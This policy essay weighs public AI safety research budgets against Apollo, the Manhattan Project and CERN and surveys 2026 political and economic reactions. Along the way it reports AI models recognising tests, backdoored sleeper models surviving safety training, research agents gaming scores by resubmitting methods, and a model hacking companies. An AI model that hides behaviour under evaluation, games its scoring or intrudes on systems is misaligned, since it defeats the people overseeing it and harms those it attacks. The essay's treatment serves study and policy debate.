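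With funding at 1% of GDP, AI safety researchers would outnumber NASA's workforce during the Apollo program. *Budget of NASA*, an encyclopedia article, puts that workforce at more than 34,000 employees and 375,000 contractors.

In a sensible $10 billion budget, much more would go to computing power than to people. Employing 4,000 researchers would cost $2 billion, and the other $8 billion would equal only about 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. With the same split, a budget of 1% of GDP would include about $260 billion for computing power, more than a third of those companies' planned investment. Chipmakers couldn't fill an extra order of that size quickly, so much of the money would go on outbidding the companies for the same chips.

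### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Politicians who invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, usually want to develop AI faster. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a US commission on China that in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The following year the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither proposed a crash program for safety, but the Manhattan Project is still a useful comparison for judging how large such a program could be.

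In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compared Manhattan and Apollo with federal energy research after the 1970s oil crises. The last column applies each program's peak share of GDP to US GDP in 2026.

| Program | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Peak year, share of GDP | Same share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
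| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 0.4% | $131 billion |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 0.4% | $131 billion |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.1% | $33 billion |

Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would therefore take two and a half times the share that either program took in its most expensive year. Jones's model assumes that such spending would continue for ten years. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* defines the lunar effort more broadly, including the robotic missions and the Gemini flights, and estimates that the same share of GDP in 2019 would have been $702 billion. A program at 1% of GDP would spend that share in a little over three years. By contrast, $10 billion is 0.03% of GDP, less than a third of the peak share for energy research.

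The two programs also had goals that anyone could check. People could see whether the bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and whether the astronauts came back from the moon. AI safety is harder to check, because a model that behaves well in every test might be safe or might have recognized the tests. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test in over 80% of some misalignment tests, compared with under 10% for the previous model. The model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misalignment.

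A safety program could still set smaller goals whose results are easy to check. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior. A government could ask for a method that finds such triggers and check whether it works, because the people who planted the triggers know what they are. This would be a real test, though success wouldn't prove that the method can find hidden aims that nobody planted.

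In some ways, AI safety has more in common with energy research than with the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Energy officials wanted many kinds of fuel, commercially viable technology and a cleaner environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, but energy research depended on companies choosing to use what researchers developed. Most AI safety methods would likewise depend on AI developers choosing to use them.

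The Manhattan Project does offer one lesson for a safety program, which is that it should back several approaches at once. The project's managers didn't know which bomb fuel they could produce, so they built plants for both uranium and plutonium. Similarly, nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. But the project cost $2.2 billion at the time, about 15 times the original estimate, and congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank check without knowing what it was for. Congress is unlikely to be that generous with an AI program that has no agreed end point.

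### A CERN for AI

Some Europeans prefer a different model, CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that 11 countries set up in 1952. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a joint laboratory with a budget of €35 billion over three years. Its core mission would be to make AI trustworthy through several lines of research. In another article, the Centre gives a range of €30–35 billion and compares it to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

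Much of this money would be spent on building an AI developer that could compete with the leading companies. The Centre for Future Generations expected the laboratory to need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to catch up by 2026. A €35 billion budget works out at €175,000 per superchip, which would also have to cover buildings, electricity and staff. So the full budget can't count as safety research. Bengio, Hinton and others recommended spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, which here would still be almost €4 billion a year.

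A joint laboratory has two advantages. Countries that share the bill have less reason to wait for each other to pay, which Chevalier identified as a problem for AI risk. Researchers could also study a powerful model without asking a company's permission. Few European researchers can do that now. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at about 5%, compared with 75% for the United States.

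But the people who want a CERN for AI don't agree on what it should do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five different concepts. The European proposal would create a rival to today's companies, whereas *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* (TIME, 2023) proposes a laboratory called MAGIC that would be the only place in the world allowed to do high-risk research on advanced AI. Without a ban on such research elsewhere, a new frontier laboratory might add one more competitor to the race.

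Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's projects fall far short of one. Bálint Pataki, one of the people behind the €35 billion proposal, told Science|Business that the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centers, would be the right vehicle for such a project. The gigafactories could supply the computers, but a laboratory also needs a research program and people to run it.

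### What automated researchers have achieved

None of these comparisons shows how much safety a dollar of research buys. A study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, offers some evidence, but only for one kind of work. The researchers examined whether AI agents could find ways to train ten common failures out of other models. The failures included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, making up facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

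For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent read a survey of past research and the results so far, then proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it.
2. A monitor, also an AI model, checked that the method didn't use test data or copy the behavior of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
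4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests, and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

The score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

For example, a method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean across the tests, which favors methods that work on all of them. Closing 81% of the gap on one test and 25% on another gives a score of 45%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero overall, however well it did on the others.

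Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it less likely that the agents had merely found tricks for particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the humans had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of easy trial and error than of who has better ideas.

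Five AI agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, or about $4 an hour each, which was less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Chips for training and scoring would add to the agents' cost.

In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These scores may overstate how well the agent's method works, because it was trying to improve results on the same automated audit that produced them. The audit also covered only the ten failures, while a company's usual training must address many more.

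There are other reasons for caution. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive heavy further training on other tasks, as a commercial model would undergo. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping for a luckier score. And Anthropic, which sells Claude, has an interest in showing that Claude can do this work. (A version of the study on its blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower "well-characterized" fits the results better.)

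An earlier experiment shows how such results can fail to carry over to production models. In April, Anthropic reported that nine agents had worked on using a weak model to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the possible improvement in a week. The agents reached 97% after another five days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant gain.

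### Does automation replace people with chips?

For failures that researchers can already measure, the limit on progress is shifting from people to computing power. Chen and colleagues found that giving AI agents a human's idea to start from made no difference to the results. A research group with a good set of tests could therefore make more progress by paying to run more agents, without hiring anyone to think of methods.

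Researchers could run short of chips sooner than one would expect from the $960. Each experiment took half an hour on one chip, but some dangerous behavior may appear only when a large model works on its own for days. An experiment that needs 1,000 chips for three days uses 144,000 times as much computing power. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could therefore progress more slowly than capabilities research, where results are easier to get.

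People would still have to check the agents' work, and there could be far too much of it. $10 billion could keep 52,000 agents running. If each tried a method about every hour and a half, as in the August study, they would try more than 280 million methods a year. Spending an hour checking each of the most promising 1% would take about 1,400 full-time staff, more than twice the number of technical researchers in 2025. Anthropic expects that evaluating research, rather than generating ideas, could become the main bottleneck.

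Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research done by AI agents could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Many of the most important questions in alignment, such as what a weaker model's honesty in tests implies about a stronger one, have no clear scoring rule, and people often get them wrong. Agents trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.

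The agents' mistakes may also be alike, because they share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If the studies share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, the chance is 10%, and more studies that rely on the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

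In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get a chance to correct them, since an error could become apparent only after a company has released the model. They want research on training agents for tasks that people can't judge well. That research can't rely on automatic scores in the same way.

Computing power can replace people in a growing part of the field. The remaining work includes inventing tests for failures that nobody has yet seen, and this is where good researchers are scarcest. A large budget should pay for those researchers before it pays for AI agents.

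### Safety research that speeds up AI

A different objection is that safety research may make AI more powerful. Training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Automated research could have the same effect more directly. Anthropic has published the software that organizes its agents, and someone could replace the safety tests with coding tests and use much the same process to search for ways to make models better at coding.

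Successful alignment research could also increase exposure to the remaining risks. CNAS argues that trust is becoming the main limit on how much the military can use AI. If officials thought alignment had improved, they might let a model issue commands or work directly on the open internet. That would be useful if they were right, but a model they had wrongly trusted could do much more damage than an isolated one.

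Defenders of public funding can argue that AI companies already have every reason to pursue capabilities, so a public grant adds little to what they would discover anyway. This argument is good for a small program but weaker for a $10 billion one, because a single idea can have an effect out of proportion to its funding. Funders can reduce the risk of speeding up AI development by favoring research with few commercial uses. For example, a method for detecting hidden triggers is less likely to speed it up than a better way of getting models to follow instructions. Funders would still have to accept some commercial benefit, since even a good detector makes a model easier to sell.

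### Weak projects and slow agencies

A field that suddenly receives far more money may run out of good proposals and start funding mediocre ones. In energy research, for example, the US government paid for large demonstration projects in the late 1970s and early 1980s that some critics thought were too elaborate and too far removed from existing research and from the market. The best-known effort was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported projects that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and the program had run into environmental, political and administrative problems.

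A program can succeed even when its funding grows quickly, as Apollo did. Its funding rose tenfold in its first few years, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that ample early money helped, because space projects without it leave hard problems unsolved and cost more in the end. But Apollo had two advantages that a safety agency would lack at first. Its managers had a defined goal to judge proposals against, and about 60% of the money went on rockets and spacecraft, which contractors could build in many factories and workshops.

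The budget could increase in stages instead. If spending started at $240 million, the high estimate of current US and British spending, and doubled every year, it would reach $10 billion in between five and six years, about as long as it takes to train new doctoral students. At each stage, officials could ask independent reviewers whether the latest grants were as good as the earlier ones, and hold the budget steady if they weren't. They would also need to protect researchers from sudden cuts, because few people will change careers for a field whose funding may collapse in five years. In all three programs that the Congressional Research Service compared, funding fell almost as quickly as it had risen.

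Government hiring could hold back even a well-planned program. CNAS notes that most of the relevant experts work for private companies. It suggests that agencies give some of them security clearances in advance, keep them on standby through existing contracts, and make it easier for them to move between companies and government. Grants to universities and nonprofits avoid civil-service pay scales, but they can be slow too. NIST obligated only 75% of its AI appropriation in fiscal 2025. If a grant takes a year to arrive, the model the researcher planned to study may be obsolete.

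### Critics who want a halt

Some critics think no research budget would be enough. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that governments should prohibit the development of superintelligent AI because AI capabilities are growing much faster than the science of controlling them, and "there is no technical solution in sight". Some people at AI companies also see no solution yet. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

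The August study doesn't refute them, because it dealt with known failures in models that people can still test and retrain, not with a system that can outwit its testers. If superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, a program that takes five years to reach full size would be too late to make it safe.

But the lack of a plan is also a reason to pay people to look for one, and a halt would give them more time. The Korea Times article treats a slowdown as a way to gain time for independent assessments of dangerous capabilities, shared monitoring of accidents and checks against secret AI development. All three need research. For example, inspectors enforcing a ban would have to tell a prohibited training run from an ordinary one, ideally without seeing a company's secrets.

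## What do the proposals show about how politicians and economists see AI risk?

American politicians talk about catastrophic AI risk far more than they did when Schumer proposed his $100 billion plan in 2019, but they have barely changed how much they spend on preventing it. Economists are also worried about AI, but mostly about job loss. Nearly 2,000 people, including many prominent economists, signed a statement on AI in July 2026 that names no other danger. Few economists have written about the risk of human extinction from AI.

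Statements are the weakest evidence of what politicians believe, because they are so easy to make. A bill takes more effort and can make enemies, though fewer if everyone knows it won't pass. Appropriations are the best evidence, since money that goes to one program can't go to another.

### From China to loss of control

In 2019 Schumer wanted more money for AI mainly to stay ahead of China. The senators who asked for $32 billion a year in 2024 still stressed innovation and national strength, and dealt with AI's dangers in a separate chapter.

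Thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reported that China also dominated a 2025 House hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", although a few members asked "excellent questions" about more advanced AI. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported that a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation that year made some Republicans nervous about the technology. But this interest in Congress looked fragile. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, AI safety advocates feared that Washington would stop listening to them, and Kokotajlo complained that AI policy "seems to be getting worse" (Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*).

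In the first half of 2026, Democrats talked mainly about workers. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in May that AI might "make a few billionaires richer but lead to millions losing their jobs", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. House Democrats held a private session on AI policy in mid-July, and an aide told Guggenheim (2026), for *AI & Tech Brief*, that the main topics would be "jobs, energy and child safety".

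A week later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack. Casar called for a hearing after reports that the same model had broken into a second company, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. In August he and 18 other Democrats wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues urged Congress to act before such an incident led to a "much larger catastrophe", then immediately warned that AI could displace millions of workers.

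The language changed more sharply in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030 (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). His warning got 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon agreed.

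Axios pointed out that Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years. Members of Congress therefore learned little from Coxon about what AI companies feared, but some of their constituents had now heard it too. Nate Soares, who campaigns against superintelligent AI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That week he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six turned up with questions such as "How much time do we have?", according to an interview that thezvi quotes.

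On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked congressional leaders to pass AI legislation urgently. They called recent cyberattacks "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. At a later Senate hearing on rogue AI, senators from both parties worried about AI systems that build their own successors. An observer quoted by thezvi thought they all wanted new laws and tougher liability for developers, though they did not necessarily talk about extinction. The observer, who was "incredibly encouraged", may have judged the senators generously.

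### What persuaded Greg Casar

Casar says AI became his top issue after his first child was born in 2025. In *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?* (Wright, 2026), he describes thinking about his child's future late at night, "between changing diapers". While on paternity leave, he sent his staff a note setting three priorities: "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction".

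thezvi credits a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The two accounts are compatible, since a new parent might well take such a book more seriously.

But Casar's public agenda changed later than either account suggests. In May he was talking about jobs. On August 12, three weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) reported that he was working on data privacy and limits on surveillance. He said then that the "foundational idea" was to keep AI from taking away people's freedoms. It was September before he and Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which Casar compared to a superweapon. He may have privately worried about mass destruction all along and waited until other people would listen.

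He told Wright that Democrats should take a clear stand against "AI billionaires" because it is morally right and "also the right thing for us to do politically". Because he gives both reasons, his case can't show how much of the change in Congress comes from conviction and how much from political advantage.

### Trump and the "hoax"

President Trump has rejected the warnings outright. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* reports that he wrote seven posts about AI on September 14, repeatedly calling the fears a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes another post in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster".

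At the United Nations a week later, Trump promised to "only encourage superintelligence", which Casar wants to ban. Trump may have meant AI in general, because he had just announced that the government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning.

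Trump's officials have attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Many of its members work on AI safety, some at leading AI companies. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains the campaign as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. The administration fears losing ground to China, and a slowdown could also hurt a stock market that AI companies have helped push up.

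Other Republican leaders have put their objections more mildly. Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, argued that China wouldn't limit its AI development just because the United States did, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. But the party is divided. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, told a conference in September that he disagreed with Trump that a strong president was all that was needed, and said some fellow Republicans had "scolded" him for raising such questions.

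The administration's actions don't quite match the president's words either. Before his September posts, it asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. It has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked Trump's science advisers for a report on the risks, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The request for a report suggests that Trump may not be sure the danger is a hoax, unless he expects the report to support that view.

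### Bills and budgets

The proposals of late 2026 are better evidence of concern than the speeches, but most would regulate companies rather than fund research. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan who called AI "the existential crisis of our time", proposed a cabinet-level agency that could inspect AI laboratories and block releases, according to Common Dreams. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, came closer to asking for money. He suggested a public-private body to test advanced models, with enough funding to attract "world-class technical talent", Guggenheim reported.

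Politicians who prefer rules to research funding may still take the risk seriously. Someone who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone has good reason to ban it before funding a study of it, and a ban would cost the industry far more than any research program would cost taxpayers. However, Sanders and Casar introduced their ban when Republicans controlled Congress, and presented it as a priority for Democrats if they won the midterms, so they were unlikely to face its consequences soon.

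Spending has changed least. CAISI's allocation has stayed at about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, even after the Hugging Face hack. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in fiscal 2027 for the group of agencies that includes CAISI. The center's current $10 million equals about one dollar in 8,000 of that. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the Republican majority, lists three "key takeaways" about the economy and exports, crime, and science and space, none of which mentions AI.

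The same bill would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which helps keep advanced technology away from foreign adversaries. That is about 41 times what CAISI gets. The comparison isn't exact, because the bureau's work covers much more than AI, but it suggests senators still find it easier to fund competition with China than research on the dangers of AI.

These figures are not final. A stopgap law funds the agencies until December 11 while Congress negotiates the full-year amounts, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

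### What 200 economists signed

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organizers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right.

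The statement is about jobs and living standards, not catastrophe. It says AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. It mentions "risks, including large-scale job displacement", and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. The word "including" leaves room for other risks, and some signatories probably had extinction in mind, but the statement doesn't mention it.

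The statement asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". It does not ask for AI safety research. A government that followed this advice might fund surveys of employers or studies of retraining, which would not help reveal whether a model has hidden aims. The statement therefore does not support spending 1% of GDP on reducing existential risk.

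Axios thought the organizers won such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed it but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it gave governments no principle to follow. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories also include people with a stake in the industry, such as the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek himself is on leave at Anthropic.

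Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, signed the statement although he has long doubted the more dramatic predictions about AI. He told Guggenheim that the speed of recent progress had surprised him. Amodei has claimed that AI agents could do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. Acemoglu still considers that "unrealistic", though he thinks AI could "definitely" do 10% of jobs within ten years.

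Acemoglu wants AI companies to build tools that make workers more productive instead of trying to replace them. This concern is different from the fear that AI will escape human control. He was due to speak in September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Sanders and union leaders were also scheduled to speak, so Acemoglu's place on the program doesn't show that he shares the institute's views on extinction.

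### Extinction in economics

Extinction risk has entered mainstream economics, but mostly through Jones's work. *American Economic Review: Insights*, a journal of the American Economic Association, published his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* in 2024. Chevalier and Lashkari then criticized the assumptions of his paper on spending in detail. Platypus Economics has since explained his reasoning to general readers, and concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety.

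Growiec and Prettner built their own model, but the rest of this work responds to Jones or explains his. The interest in the topic shows that economists can now treat extinction as a respectable research question. It doesn't show that most of them think the risk is high, and even Jones tried a wide range of probabilities instead of defending one.

Other economists doubt the premise of the July statement. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replied, "You must be kidding", Axios reported. He objected that policymakers would be steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Gans accepts that AI could be powerful but thinks a superintelligence would have no reason to kill people.

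Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce employment. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month before the statement, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. The sample is small, and someone who expects no net change could still want to prepare for upheaval.

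### What the public thinks

The public is more worried about AI risk than politicians or economists are. In a WYSO interview, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar cited a poll in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. The table compares this poll with others from 2026. The questions are paraphrases from news and commentary, so differences of a few points mean little.

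| Poll and date | People asked | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, May | Americans | How will AI affect the number of jobs? | 65% say it will decrease | CBS News |
| David Shor, September | Voters | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% say very or somewhat likely | thezvi |
| David Shor, September | Voters | How likely is widespread job loss from AI in five to ten years? | 80% say very or somewhat likely | thezvi |
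| Politico, published by September | Americans | How large is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% say at least moderate | Forlini |
| Data for Progress, published by September | Americans | Do you support an immediate ban on superintelligence? | About 70% yes, 25% no | WYSO |
| AP-NORC, published by October | Adults | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% say yes | Wright |
| NBC, published by October | Adults | Which party do you trust to handle AI? | 44% neither, 5% both equally | Wright |
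| NBC exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Did AI and data centers weigh heavily on your vote? | More than half say yes | Lau and colleagues |

Some of these questions make it easy to sound worried. A person who thinks AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity could reasonably agree that it "could" threaten our survival. Data for Progress is also a progressive think tank, and respondents can support a ban without considering its downsides.

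Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. AI looks much more important in the exit poll, but that poll's question combined AI with data centers, which many voters dislike because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills.

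None of these questions is about research. A voter who wants AI to slow down might be happy to pay for safety research, or might see it as another subsidy for technology companies.

### Other explanations for the shift

Voter pressure can explain a lot of what politicians have done, even if their beliefs haven't changed. It fits the House Democrats' focus on jobs, energy and child safety in July, and the sudden interest after Coxon's warning spread. It also fits the lack of research money, because a grant program for alignment wouldn't lower electricity bills. But it doesn't easily explain why Republicans such as Roy broke with a president who could punish them.

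Competition with China was a good explanation for the large sums proposed between 2019 and 2024. By late 2026, politicians were citing China both for and against limits on AI. Johnson and Guthrie cited it as a reason to avoid rules, while Casar argued that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. According to Shor, large majorities in both parties wanted immediate action even after hearing about the risk from China. The rivalry may still be the easiest argument for funding CAISI, whose work includes analyzing Chinese models.

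Critics on the left and right suspect that AI companies are spreading fear for their own benefit. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending so heavily, and a collective slowdown would let each save money without falling behind. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of amplifying fears to shape regulation in its favor. Roy wondered whether AI executives might want a monopoly.

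According to Truthout, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing at least $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring 50 people. A company could support that bill both because it fears a catastrophe and because it wants to limit the government's power to interfere.

But the companies have also worked hard against regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two biggest AI funding networks then spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, about five times CAISI's annual allocation. They cut back before the general election after seeing how unpopular AI was. thezvi adds that AI companies discourage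 their current staff from discussing extinction, which makes it less likely that the companies are running a scare campaign.

Charitable donors have paid for some of the campaign against AI risk. The Future of Life Institute ran the conference where Roy and Casar spoke, and Guggenheim describes new groups in Washington introducing lawmakers to ideas that would have seemed "outlandish just a year ago". Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which could soon greatly increase this funding. HR NEWS notes that supporters of tougher rules also have donors and a transparency problem.

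Soares's experience suggests that advocates' funding can't by itself explain the change in September, because they had been trying to reach lawmakers for years without much success. But the funding probably meant that when Congress became alarmed, advocates were ready with an explanation and a list of demands. Those demands were mostly for bans and rules, which may be one reason so little of the new legislation includes money for research.

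The Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation best explain the timing, and voter pressure best explains why so many politicians responded. But Congress could lose interest again if a year passes without another serious incident, as advocates feared it would after GPT-5.

### What a change of priorities would look like in a budget

If Congress had changed its priorities, it would have appropriated a separate minimum sum for AI safety research. For fiscal 2026, it instead set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole and only a maximum for CAISI.

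Safety funding would also have to grow as a share of federal AI spending. The $27 million that the administration wants for CAISI is less than 1% of the $3.3 billion in federal non-defense AI research and development. Spending even 6% on safety research would take about $200 million a year. That would be a tiny part of the federal budget, but Congress couldn't reach it with a small increase to an existing program.

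The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's total by over half. An increase during such cuts is stronger evidence of a change in priorities than its size alone suggests. But most of the increase would pay for testing, and money for safety research would be more convincing evidence if the agency committed it and outsiders could read the results.

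Politicians who would rather ban dangerous AI than study it should face a similar test. A ban needs inspectors, computer experts and ways to detect secret training runs. If Congress created the agency that Sanders and Casar want but gave it a staff of only 20, it would be hard to believe that members expected it to prevent human extinction.

Democrats take over the appropriations committees in January 2027. If Congress extends the stopgap law into that month, Democrats could still change CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027. Otherwise, their first full budget will be for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If they give the center $10 million again, they won't be able to blame a Republican majority.
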